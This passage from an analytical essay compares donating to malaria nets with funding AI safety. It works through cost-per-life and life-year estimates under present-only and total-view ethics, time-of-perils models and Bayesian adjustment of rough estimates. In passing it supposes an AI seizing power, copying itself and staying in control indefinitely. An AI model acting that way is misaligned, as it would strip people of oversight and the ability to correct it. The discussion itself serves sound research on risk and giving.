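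The calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death. A small group might use superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, and medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them alive in misery. Including some of these outcomes lowers the acceptable risk. But an AI that seized power might not kill everyone, and Bostrom points out that this makes a higher chance of losing control acceptable.

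Long life also may not require superintelligence. If researchers slowed ageing by other means, people would have time to wait decades for safer AI. Bostrom accepts this, and gives an example in which a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years could make it sensible to launch superintelligence in 50 years. A donor who wants the 1,400 years but is appalled by the gamble could therefore fund research on ageing.

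Some people feel that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more years would add little. On this view, much of the benefit of longer lives disappears, and the young stand to lose most from an early launch. Bostrom suspects that this feeling comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who value a year in hospital so highly would probably want many more in good health.

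### Donations that slow AI down

If donors accept that very long lives are possible, reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe becomes much more valuable, because each person saved could gain 1,400 years of life instead of 40. But some groups try to reduce the risk by delaying AI, and the same assumption makes delay more harmful.

If superintelligence were safe and could end all deaths as soon as it arrived, 170,000 people would die for each day it was delayed. Spending $1 billion on nets averts about 244,000 deaths, so a delay of a day and a half would cancel the benefit. The assumption is extreme, because new treatments would take time to reach everybody. However, a day's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.002 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.8 points.

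How easy that is depends on how people use the time. A year in which safety researchers study a nearly finished system might lower the risk by far more than 0.8 points. But if one company stops and a more reckless one catches up, the risk might rise. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, push development into secret military projects, or become permanent. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause could bring more money into safety work.

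The case for donating to an AI safety organisation therefore depends on what it is trying to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and his co-author Nate Soares now call for an indefinite global ban on advanced AI. By Bostrom's calculation, a very long ban would be a disaster for almost everyone alive unless the risk was extreme and safety work made very little progress. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it would not cause this harm.

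Lifland and colleagues may disagree with Bostrom about a short pause less than it seems. They want the whole industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If their forecasts are right, the stage at which Bostrom favours a pause could begin within about a year.

Global health donors have their own reason to care when superintelligence is launched. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If he is right, anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off would want superintelligence sooner. The argument is weaker for the children who sleep under malaria nets, because although many die very young, those who survive infancy could wait decades for a safer launch.

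### The saved child could live for 1,400 years too

If superintelligence goes well, a child saved from malaria in 2028 also stands to live for 1,400 years. Multiplying the benefits of AI safety by 35 without counting these extra years for nets would make AI safety look about 23 times better than it should (1,400 ÷ 60).

Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone. Nets avert a death for $4,100, and the child then has a (1 − *p*) chance of surviving into the long future. Leaving out the few years before AI arrives, the expected gain is:

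- **Nets:** deaths averted × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years
- **AI safety:** people alive × absolute risk reduction × 1,400 years

The 1,400 appears in both lines, so it cancels. The comparison then depends on the cost per life, with the benefit of nets discounted for the chance that the child dies in the catastrophe. The table calculates this using Lifland's $3 billion and Lewis's $100 billion, the previous section's two estimates of the cost of cutting the risk by a relative 1%.

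| Cost per life that reaches the long future | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | $4,600 | $8,200 |
| AI safety at $3 billion for a 1% relative cut | $370 | $73 |
| AI safety at $100 billion for a 1% relative cut | $12,000 | $2,400 |

If the risk is 10%, the better gift still depends on the price of safety. If it is 50%, AI safety is better at both prices. At the higher price, the two gifts are equal when the risk is about 23%, or about 30% without the discount on nets.

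To match nets, $1 billion of AI safety work has to lower the risk by 0.0027 percentage points if the risk is 10%, or 0.0015 points if it is 50%. With ordinary lifespans, a donor who counted life-years needed a reduction of 0.0045 points. When everyone may live for 1,400 years, it hardly matters that a saved child has 20 more years left than the average person. Long lives therefore favour AI safety, but only by a factor of about 1.7 at 10% risk and 3 at 50%, far less than 35.

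Other differences don't cancel. If superintelligence arrives in 20 years, about a sixth of the people alive today will have died, while most of the children saved by nets will still be under 25. This makes AI safety about a fifth more expensive per life and barely changes the cost per life for nets. Unequal access to treatment could matter more, and it favours AI safety. A child in a Congolese village might get rejuvenation medicine long after most people do, or never. If the child had half the average person's chance of getting it, the cost of nets per long life would double.

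Donors who are unsure about the 1,400 years can leave them out without changing the result much. If survivors have a 1% chance of a very long life, the saved child can expect about 73 years and the average person about 54, so the child's advantage shrinks from 50% to 37%. A 10% chance shrinks it to about 10%.

### What early AI means for health charities

Beliefs about AI also affect which health and poverty programmes a donor should choose. If AI will soon either kill everyone or make everyone rich, a benefit that arrives in 20 years is worth little, because the recipient will be either dead or too rich to need it.

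This matters for nets because the DRC grant's score of 16 times GiveWell's benchmark depends partly on what children earn as adults. Preventing young children's deaths accounts for only about 9 of the 16. Cash from GiveDirectly scores about 3 or 4 times the benchmark, and poor families spend much of the money soon after they get it.

Suppose AI transforms the world in five years, people who survive have ordinary lifespans, and the value of saving a child is proportional to the years the child gains. A child saved now gains five years if AI kills everyone and 60 if it doesn't.

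- At 10% risk, the average is 54.5 years. Nets score about 8 with nothing added for later earnings.
- At 50% risk, the average is 32.5 years. Nets score about 5.

Nets still beat cash at 50% risk, but only by a little. If the risk were much higher, cash or pain relief would be better because people benefit from them straight away. But if survivors live for 1,400 years, nets are far ahead. A child saved at 50% risk then gains about 700 years on average, and nets score more than 100. Someone who expects superintelligence to go well should therefore favour saving lives over raising incomes, while someone who expects it to go badly may favour the reverse.

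An early transformation could also make it more attractive to fund treatments that keep people alive until there is a cure. Suppose a medicine costs $200 a year and a patient needs it for 40 years. Keeping the patient alive costs $8,000, about twice as much as saving a child with malaria nets. If a cure arrives in five years, the medicine costs only $1,000. But a donor would have to be very confident about the date, because the patient may die if treatment stops after five years and there is still no cure.

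Most donors have no single date in mind, but they can treat the yearly chance of a transformation as a discount rate. If that chance is 10%, a benefit 20 years away has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of arriving in a world that still resembles this one. This discount removes most of the value of schooling whose benefits come in adulthood, but very little of the value of a bed net that protects a child for the next two years.

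The same discount affects whether to give now. A donor who invests $5,000 for ten years at 5% above inflation ends up with about $8,100. With a 10% yearly chance that AI makes health donations pointless, there is only a 35% chance that the money will still be useful. Waiting is then worth about as much as giving $2,800 today. To break even, the investment would have to earn 11% a year. If the donor thinks the yearly chance is 1%, a 5% return is more than enough, and there is no need to hurry on account of AI. (Saving money for later AI safety grants raises different questions.)

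Bostrom expects that even medical breakthroughs from nearly superintelligent AI would need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. A superhuman AI researcher would therefore not by itself end malaria in the DRC, and nets that AMF hands out in 2029 could still be saving children well after the dates in the November forecasts.

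## What changes when future generations count

On the total view, a happy life in the year 5000 is worth as much as one today, so the harm of extinction depends mainly on how many people would otherwise have lived. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers can host conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

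Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A year's pause in AI development would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. For a donor who counts only people alive now and expects superintelligence to end all deaths on arrival, the pause would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

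In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare this kind of work with bed nets. They assume that nets save a life for $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century at 0.1% or more, and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At those minimums, the spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The table shows how many lives $100 would then save under three estimates of the number of future people.

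| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

The bottom row assumes that 10 billion people per century live on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system is enough to produce the middle row's figure. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives.

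Even in the bottom row, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as nets. But if only people alive today count, $1 billion of AI safety work would need to achieve three times that row's 0.001-point reduction to match nets. Someone who accepts these figures should therefore fund nets if only existing people count, and AI safety if future people count too. The AI figures are also the least certain in the table. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of what AI safety work achieves, whereas estimates of asteroid risk can draw on counts of asteroids.

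### A dangerous future is a short one

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but objects that people who think extinction is likely can't also expect humanity to last a million years.

He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

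v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival brings this century's value, *v*, plus the same prospects as before, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. So the donor gains:

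fr × v/r = fv

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a risk of 2% adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

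For donors who count only people alive today, a higher risk makes AI safety a better buy. In Thorstad's model, however, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, and cutting it by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%, because a world that avoids one catastrophe will probably suffer another soon.

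More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth half as much as this century. If centuries are instead equally valuable but the same cut applies to all of them, it is worth five ninths as much as this century.

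In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Earth could hold 10¹⁴ people over the next million years, but the expected number is only about 40 billion if existential risk is 20% a century, and a trillion if it is 1%. This removes most, but not all, of AI safety's lead over nets. At Greaves and MacAskill's estimated cost, $100 given to AI safety would still save about 0.05 lives at 20% risk, twice as many as nets, and about one life at 1% risk.

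The same correction does more to weaken the case for work on a small part of the total risk. Gregory Lewis took his cost of reducing the risk from a biosecurity paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, they estimated that preventing engineered pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per life-year, assuming that humanity would otherwise last for a million years. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and lets the spending reduce pandemic risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per life-year.

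His other correction is for low birth rates. Estimates like 10¹⁴ assume that people will keep filling the available space, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Nobody can forecast family size a thousand years ahead, and conscious software could multiply without births. But a donor who relies on a figure like 10²⁴ assumes that something will reverse the present trend.

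### A time of perils

The future can still be enormously valuable if the risk is high now and later falls to almost nothing. This is the time of perils hypothesis, named by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life at today's value. In these calculations, the risk is 20% a century until the perils end.

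| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the perils never end, the cut in risk is worth 0.1 centuries. For it to be worth 160 centuries, the perils must end within two centuries and the risk must fall 2,000-fold permanently. If the perils last much longer, humanity will probably die out before they end, whatever a donor does now.

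Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds all of them too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped. But even if every country cared about the whole world's safety instead of only its own, a country with 5% of the world's people would have only 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks.

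Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people in the model grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the worst risks come from new technology. Safety research can add to these risks, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

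Thorstad mentions the possibility that matters most here, that AI might end the time of perils, but leaves it aside as too large for his paper. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a superintelligent AI in control of the world could watch every part of society, copy itself and stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts. Such an AI might keep the risk of extinction low for millions of years. Part of the danger from AI may also arise only once. Nuclear weapons threaten people for as long as they exist, but if humanity builds a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, people may not have to survive the dangers of building one again.

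This argument is better than the three Thorstad rejects because it doesn't depend on people becoming much wiser or more patient than they have ever been. It does need more than a successful launch, because if many rival AI systems keep developing weapons, the risk might fall for a decade and then rise again. The power that could keep humanity safe could also keep a dictator's successors in place forever, so Greaves and MacAskill discuss it as a danger.

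Luke Muehlhauser's claim that an intelligence explosion will determine the far future is thus a version of the time of perils hypothesis. A donor who thinks that AI will be important but that later centuries will be just as dangerous has rejected most of the long-run case for AI safety, even if they accept the total view and believe AI could kill everyone.

Donors don't have to be certain either way, and averaging over the possibilities changes the answer a good deal. If someone gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table and otherwise expects a 20% risk forever, the cut is worth about 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. A commenter on the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* prefers the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work to Thorstad's for this reason, because Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the long-run risk. But more than nine tenths of the 1.7 centuries then comes from a scenario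 that the donor thinks is 99% likely to be false. (Whether to act on small chances of huge gains is a question for the next section.)

### Lewis's estimate with everyone included

Lewis's 2018 estimate is a good test of how much the moral view matters, because it is easy to add future people and leave everything else as it was. With Lewis's risk of 0.01% a year and a 1% relative cut for $1 billion, the gain by Thorstad's formula is 1% of the value of one year:

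- One year of life for 8.2 billion people is 8.2 billion life-years.
- 1% of 8.2 billion = 82 million life-years.
- $1 billion ÷ 82 million = about $12 per life-year.

A longer calculation gives the same answer. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity can expect to last another 10,000 years, which is 82 trillion life-years if the population stays the same. Cutting the risk by a hundredth lowers it by one in a million, and a millionth of 82 trillion life-years is 82 million life-years.

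Lewis's central values gave a cost of about $4,000 per life-year when counting only present people. The $12 should be compared with this figure rather than with the $9,200 in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which is a mean. Counting future people too makes the work more than 300 times as cost-effective, because extinction would take 32.5 years from the average living person but 10,000 years from humanity.

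Nets cost about $70 per life-year. If only present people count, nets are nearly 60 times as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. If future people count too, reducing extinction risk is about six times as cost-effective, and a $5,000 donation to it would buy roughly 410 expected life-years, compared with 73 from nets. Both calculations use the same extinction risk and the same cost of reducing it, so the ranking reverses only because of whose lives count.

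However, a donor who counts future people also has to predict what the future will be like. The table holds Lewis's cut of one in a million per $1 billion constant and varies what comes afterwards.

| What the donor counts or expects | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Only present people count | $4,000 |
| The risk stays at 0.01% a year and the population at 8.2 billion | $12 |
| The risk soon falls to 0.01% a *century* | $0.12 |
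| The risk soon rises to 20% a century | $270 |
| Birth rates stay low and only 30 billion more people are ever born | $420 |
| As in the second row, but each year of delay makes a benefit worth 1% less | $1,200 |

Nets are again the better choice in the last three rows. The bottom row assumes a value judgment that few moral philosophers would accept, because it makes a death 500 years from now less than a hundredth as bad as one today. The two rows above it assume ordinary predictions that a firm believer in the total view might well make.

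The cost of reducing the risk matters just as much here. Eli Lifland's figure is 33 times lower than Lewis's, and at that cost, reducing the risk would beat bed nets in every row of the table except the first.

### The descendants of a saved child

The comparison so far has understated the value of nets relative to AI safety. It counts everyone who will live because humanity survives, but only 60 years of life for a child saved from malaria. It leaves out any descendants that child may have.

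Suppose saving one child permanently adds one person to the world's population. If humanity can expect to last 10,000 years, the $4,100 it costs to save a child with nets buys about 10,000 life-years, at 41 cents each. Nets are then about 30 times as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk, which costs $12 per life-year.

The factor of 30 is the same as when only lives saved today count, where nets cost $4,100 per life and AI safety costs about $120,000 on Lewis's central values. AI safety offers a small chance of saving the whole future, and each life saved by nets makes the whole future larger by one part in 8.2 billion. Both benefits grow in proportion to the size of the future, so it cancels out, just as the 1,400-year lifespans did. Counting future generations therefore favours AI safety only if the effect of nets on population fades.

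Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this fading is an assumption of the usual argument, in which humanity recovers from any disaster short of extinction, so only extinction changes the long-run population. They test this assumption against three models of how many children people have, by asking what would happen if half of humanity suddenly disappeared.

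- **Social norms:** People go on having as many children as their culture expects. The population stays half as large as it would have been.
- **Thomas Malthus's model:** Land and other resources limit the population. The survivors have more each, so they have more children until the population recovers.
- **The Barro–Becker model:** This is the standard economic model of modern families. Workers become scarce and wages rise, so people can afford more children but lose more pay by taking time to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from losses of less than 13%, while larger losses grow over time.

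Only Malthus's model guarantees recovery, and economists generally think it describes modern families badly, since birth rates have fallen as people have become richer.

Nets increase the population by a tiny amount, and in the Barro–Becker model part of that increase would fade. Alexandrie and Eden therefore design a gift whose effect should last. Parents in the model decide how many children to have based on wages and wealth, which depend on how much capital there is per worker. If people and capital increase in the same proportion, wages stay the same and the population stays larger. The world has about $40,000 of capital per person, so for each life saved, the gift provides $5,000 for nets and $40,000 of new investment. At $45,000 per life, $100 makes the population permanently larger by about 0.0022 people. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, that adds up to 275 billion future lives.

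They note that this is about 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill expect from pandemic prevention, but don't compare it with Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety. That figure, a trillion lives per $100, is nearly four times higher. If nets alone had a lasting effect at $4,100 per life, they would add about three trillion.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the 275 billion literally. It holds only if families keep behaving as the Barro–Becker model predicts for as long as humanity exists, and if machines and buildings can always replace scarce natural resources. The investment also has to come from money that someone would otherwise have spent on consumption, and the returns have to reach the people whose lives the nets saved. The calculation also leaves out how a larger population affects the pace of invention.

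Their more general claim, that preventing smaller disasters can be as cost-effective as preventing extinction, also assumes that governments already divide their money so that a dollar does equal good for the present generation wherever they spend it. That is plainly false for nets, because US agencies will spend $10 million to save an American life, far more than it costs to save a life with nets. A donor should therefore use the actual costs of the two gifts, as the comparison above does.

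Parents who lose a baby often have another, so some children saved by nets take the place of siblings who would have been born later. This is another reason to expect less than one extra person per child saved. But the effect doesn't have to last forever for nets to match the reduction of extinction risk. At Lewis's price, they match if each child saved keeps the population one person larger for about 340 years.

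Whether the effect lasts that long depends on what kind of future the donor expects. In a world with low birth rates, where only 30 billion more people are ever born, reducing extinction risk costs $420 per life-year. Nets cost about $14 per life-year if the saved child accounts for an average share of that smaller future. But if AI lets machines or digital minds multiply until they run out of energy and materials, Malthus's model applies again, as Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge. Resources would then determine the size of the population, so one more child in the Congo in 2028 would not change it. In most of the futures with the largest populations, therefore, the effect of nets fades and the case for AI safety is strongest.

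### Would it be a coincidence?

Supporters of AI safety often reply that it would be odd if the charity that saves the most lives now also did the most for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill allow that bed nets might be best for the far future, but they think it unlikely. They use Lewis's phrase for such a result, a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

The suspicion is reasonable when nobody can say why the two goals should coincide. If a donor starts with bed nets, hears the long-run argument and then concludes that nets are also best for the distant future, the donor has probably been looking for an excuse. Alexandrie and Eden offer a reason. In models where changes in population last, whatever adds the most people now also adds the most people later, so a charity that is very good at saving lives has an advantage in the long run too.

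Even so, this is only an argument that nets might beat AI safety. If the aim is a larger population over thousands of years, preventing malaria is unlikely to be the cheapest way to achieve it. Changing how many children people want might do far more, and Thorstad suggests that such efforts could matter as much as preventing extinction, or more. Someone who buys nets to increase the population in the far future should be willing to give them up for something better at raising birth rates. Few people who give to AMF would want to do that, and a donor who finds the idea absurd probably has other reasons for choosing nets.

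### Nobody can see that far ahead

Saving a child has many long-run effects besides changing the size of the population. A healthier country may grow richer, and a richer world may take more care to avoid disasters, or may reach dangerous technologies sooner. By Bostrom's figures, if bed nets sped up or delayed the settlement of space by a thousandth of a second, they would add or lose ten billion lives, and no one could ever find out which had happened.

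Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill think it matters little for everyday choices. Going to the shops on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will change who is born centuries from now, but the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. They argue that AI safety work is different because people do it to make AI safer. It may fail or backfire, but they think it too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

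That is fair, but being slightly more likely to help than to harm may not be enough. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and otherwise does equal harm, its cost rises from $12 to about $60 per life-year, only just better than nets. At 55%, the cost is about $120, and nets are better. At Lifland's price, the project would need only slightly better than even odds of helping to beat nets.

People who worry about AI disagree about which work helps. In a forum thread about Thorstad's criticisms, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one commenter notes that supporters of long-run causes can't agree whether speeding up "safe" AI research lowers the risk or raises it. Another answers that a donor who finds AI too confusing can fund asteroid detection, which is much easier to understand. But asteroid detection does more good than bed nets only if very many people will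 live in the future, and someone who expects a dangerous AI within ten years has little reason to fund a search for an asteroid that might arrive in 80 years.

Donors who want to help the far future may be missing something important that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a well-meaning person in the Middle Ages, who might have backed a violent campaign to spread Christianity. The most useful thing might have been to bring the scientific revolution forward, but nobody had thought of it. They reply that people can only act on what they know, and that they can set aside some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of. They add that a donor who doesn't know what works can pay for research to find out, or invest the money until someone does.

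Thorstad is less reassured, because if earlier calculations overlooked the risk from other causes, the risk in later centuries and the fall in birth rates, they have probably overlooked other things too, and nobody knows how those would change the answer. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails on some inputs. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves a thousandth of a life, 1/25 of what it would save if spent on nets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that others disagree.

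A donor might decide that the far-future effects of both gifts are unknowable and consider only the effects on people alive now and perhaps their grandchildren. The choice then depends again mostly on how much it costs to reduce the risk.

### Whether the future will be good

All these figures assume that future lives will be worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, since most people already think their lives are worthwhile and a civilisation that could settle the stars should be able to provide at least tolerable conditions. But on the total view, misery counts against the future, so if future lives are bad on average and there are enough of them, preventing extinction does more harm than good.

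Doubt about whether the future will be good has the same effect as doubt about whether the work helps. If a donor thinks there is a 60% chance that the future will be good and a 40% chance that it will be equally bad, the expected value of preserving it is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. For a donor with both doubts, the two reductions multiply to a twenty-fifth, which raises the cost per life-year from $12 to about $300. Doubt about the future also shrinks the far-future benefits of nets, but not the value of the child's own 60 years.

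Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI safety work does more than prevent extinction. An AI that took power might build a huge civilisation, and so might a dictator with AI police and AI soldiers. A vast population would exist either way, so a donor who expects the future to be bad still has reason to make it less bad. How much an AI takeover would matter then depends on how good life would be for those who came after it, many of whom might be AI systems. The total view would count any happiness they had in full, but if their lives were miserable, the result could be far worse than an empty universe.

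This reply applies to some AI safety organisations more than others. Research on keeping AI honest, or on preventing a small group from using it to seize power, could improve the future for people who would exist anyway. On a pessimist's view, work aimed only at stopping AI from killing everyone would benefit only the people alive at the time. A donor who accepts the total view but doubts that the future will be good should therefore ask what difference an organisation's work would make if humanity were going to survive regardless.

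## Comparing a measured estimate with a guess

GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 per death averted is based on randomised trials, household surveys and the price of nets. Eli Lifland's estimate of $375 per life saved by AI safety work is based on an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that Lifland could not fully interpret. Someone who gives to the cheaper option because of these numbers is treating them as equally reliable.

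Holden Karnofsky objected to choosing by raw estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they simply compared the two estimates, they would let the child drown and fund the research.

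He also compared a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers, deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would score the restaurants like this:

- **Three reviews:** (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97
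- **200 reviews:** (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before looking at the evidence on a particular case. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for using ten of them. Karnofsky recalled that the site had once used more, and that little-known beers rose sharply in the rankings when it lowered the number. Choosing a prior is harder for donors, because nobody knows how much good the average gift does.

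Toby Ord agreed that estimates need this correction, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value, which few people dispute, with the method of calculating it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, replied that the objection to explicit calculation was practical but still very general. He argued that expected value may be the right goal, but people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs often do worse than people who use rules of thumb.

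### The adjustment in powers of ten

Amodei's formula averages the prior and the new estimate, weighting each by one divided by the square of its likely error. Gifts can differ by huge factors in how much good they do, so powers of ten are the easiest scale to use. On this scale, 0 means AI safety and nets are equally good, 1 means AI safety is 10 times better, and −1 means nets are 10 times better.

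Suppose the donor's prior is 0 on a log10 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the donor sees about a two-thirds chance that AI safety is between a third as good as nets and three times as good. The donor then finds a rough estimate that AI safety is 10 times better. Its error is 1.5 on the same scale, so it could easily be 30 times too high or too low. That factor of 30 is close to the 33-fold gap between Lifland's and Gregory Lewis's prices for the same relative cut in risk.

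- Weight on the prior: 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4
- Weight on the estimate: 1 ÷ 1.5² = 0.44
- Adjusted answer: (4 × 0 + 0.44 × 1) ÷ 4.44 = 0.1
- 10^0.1 = about 1.3

The adjustment shrinks a tenfold lead to one of about 30%. If good trials had shown the same tenfold lead with an error of only a factor of two, the adjusted lead would have been more than fivefold.

A donor with a wider prior gives the estimate more weight. In the table, "middle answer" means the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below.

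| Standard deviation of the prior | What the donor thought likely beforehand | Middle answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Within a factor of 3 either way | 1.3 times better | 2.3 times |
| 1 | Within a factor of 10 | 2 times | 13 times |
| 1.5 | Within a factor of 30 | 3.2 times | 62 times |
| 2 | Within a factor of 100 | 4.4 times | 200 times |

Someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation should use the last column. A small chance that AI safety is 1,000 times better than nets raises the average far more than an equal chance that it is 1,000 times worse lowers it. Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the main reply to Karnofsky's post, makes this objection.

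It is mathematically correct, but the averages depend heavily on small chances of extreme values. In the third row, half of the 62 comes from a 0.7% chance that AI safety is more than 1,200 times as good as nets. The donor's average before seeing any estimate was about 390, so an estimate that favoured AI safety tenfold lowered it. A donor who relies on the average is relying mostly on the shape of the prior far from its centre, which nobody knows.

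### Who could hold which prior

A standard deviation of 0.5 suits someone who thinks clever people have looked hard for good giving opportunities in every field, so the best option in one field is unlikely to be vastly better than the best in another. It is too small for a prior about charity in general. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of even a hundredfold difference would be about 1 in 30,000.

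The centre of the prior matters too. Nets are among the best gifts anyone has found, so a donor could reasonably expect an unfamiliar alternative to be worse. Suppose the prior is centred on nets being 10 times better, with a standard deviation of 1. After the same rough estimate in favour of AI safety, nets are still ahead by a factor of 2.4 in the middle case. But a donor who counts future generations fully may have good reason to start with a prior that strongly favours AI safety, because the adjustment corrects for errors in measuring a benefit, and deciding to count more people is not such an error.

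David Barry, a commenter on the 2011 post, used similar arithmetic to explain a disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give. By one estimate, treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100. Barry assumed that a charity this good would be in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for $4,500. If they differ only tenfold, the typical one saves a life for $260, and donors can trust the charities as a whole much more readily.

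Lewis thought his cost estimate was conservative, so Kaas also warns that a donor who shrinks it further may be applying the same caution twice.

Kaas's central claim is that only an extreme prior can defeat the case for reducing existential risk. He cites a talk in which Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute estimated that a dollar of AI risk research saves eight people now alive. If this estimate is either exactly right or completely wrong, and nets avert one death per $4,100, then nets save more lives per dollar in expectation only if the chance that the estimate is right is below about 1 in 33,000.

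But an estimate can be badly wrong and still have some value. Lifland, who was not hostile to AI safety, arrived at a cost per life 3,000 times higher than Salamon's. Using Lewis's price for the same relative cut in risk, the cost would be about 100,000 times higher than Salamon's. A donor doesn't need an extreme prior to expect errors of that size, because people who took the question seriously have disagreed by that much.

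### Picking the best-looking option

When a donor compares several charities and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that charity is often good, but its estimate is usually too high. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the chosen charity will, on average, do less good than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

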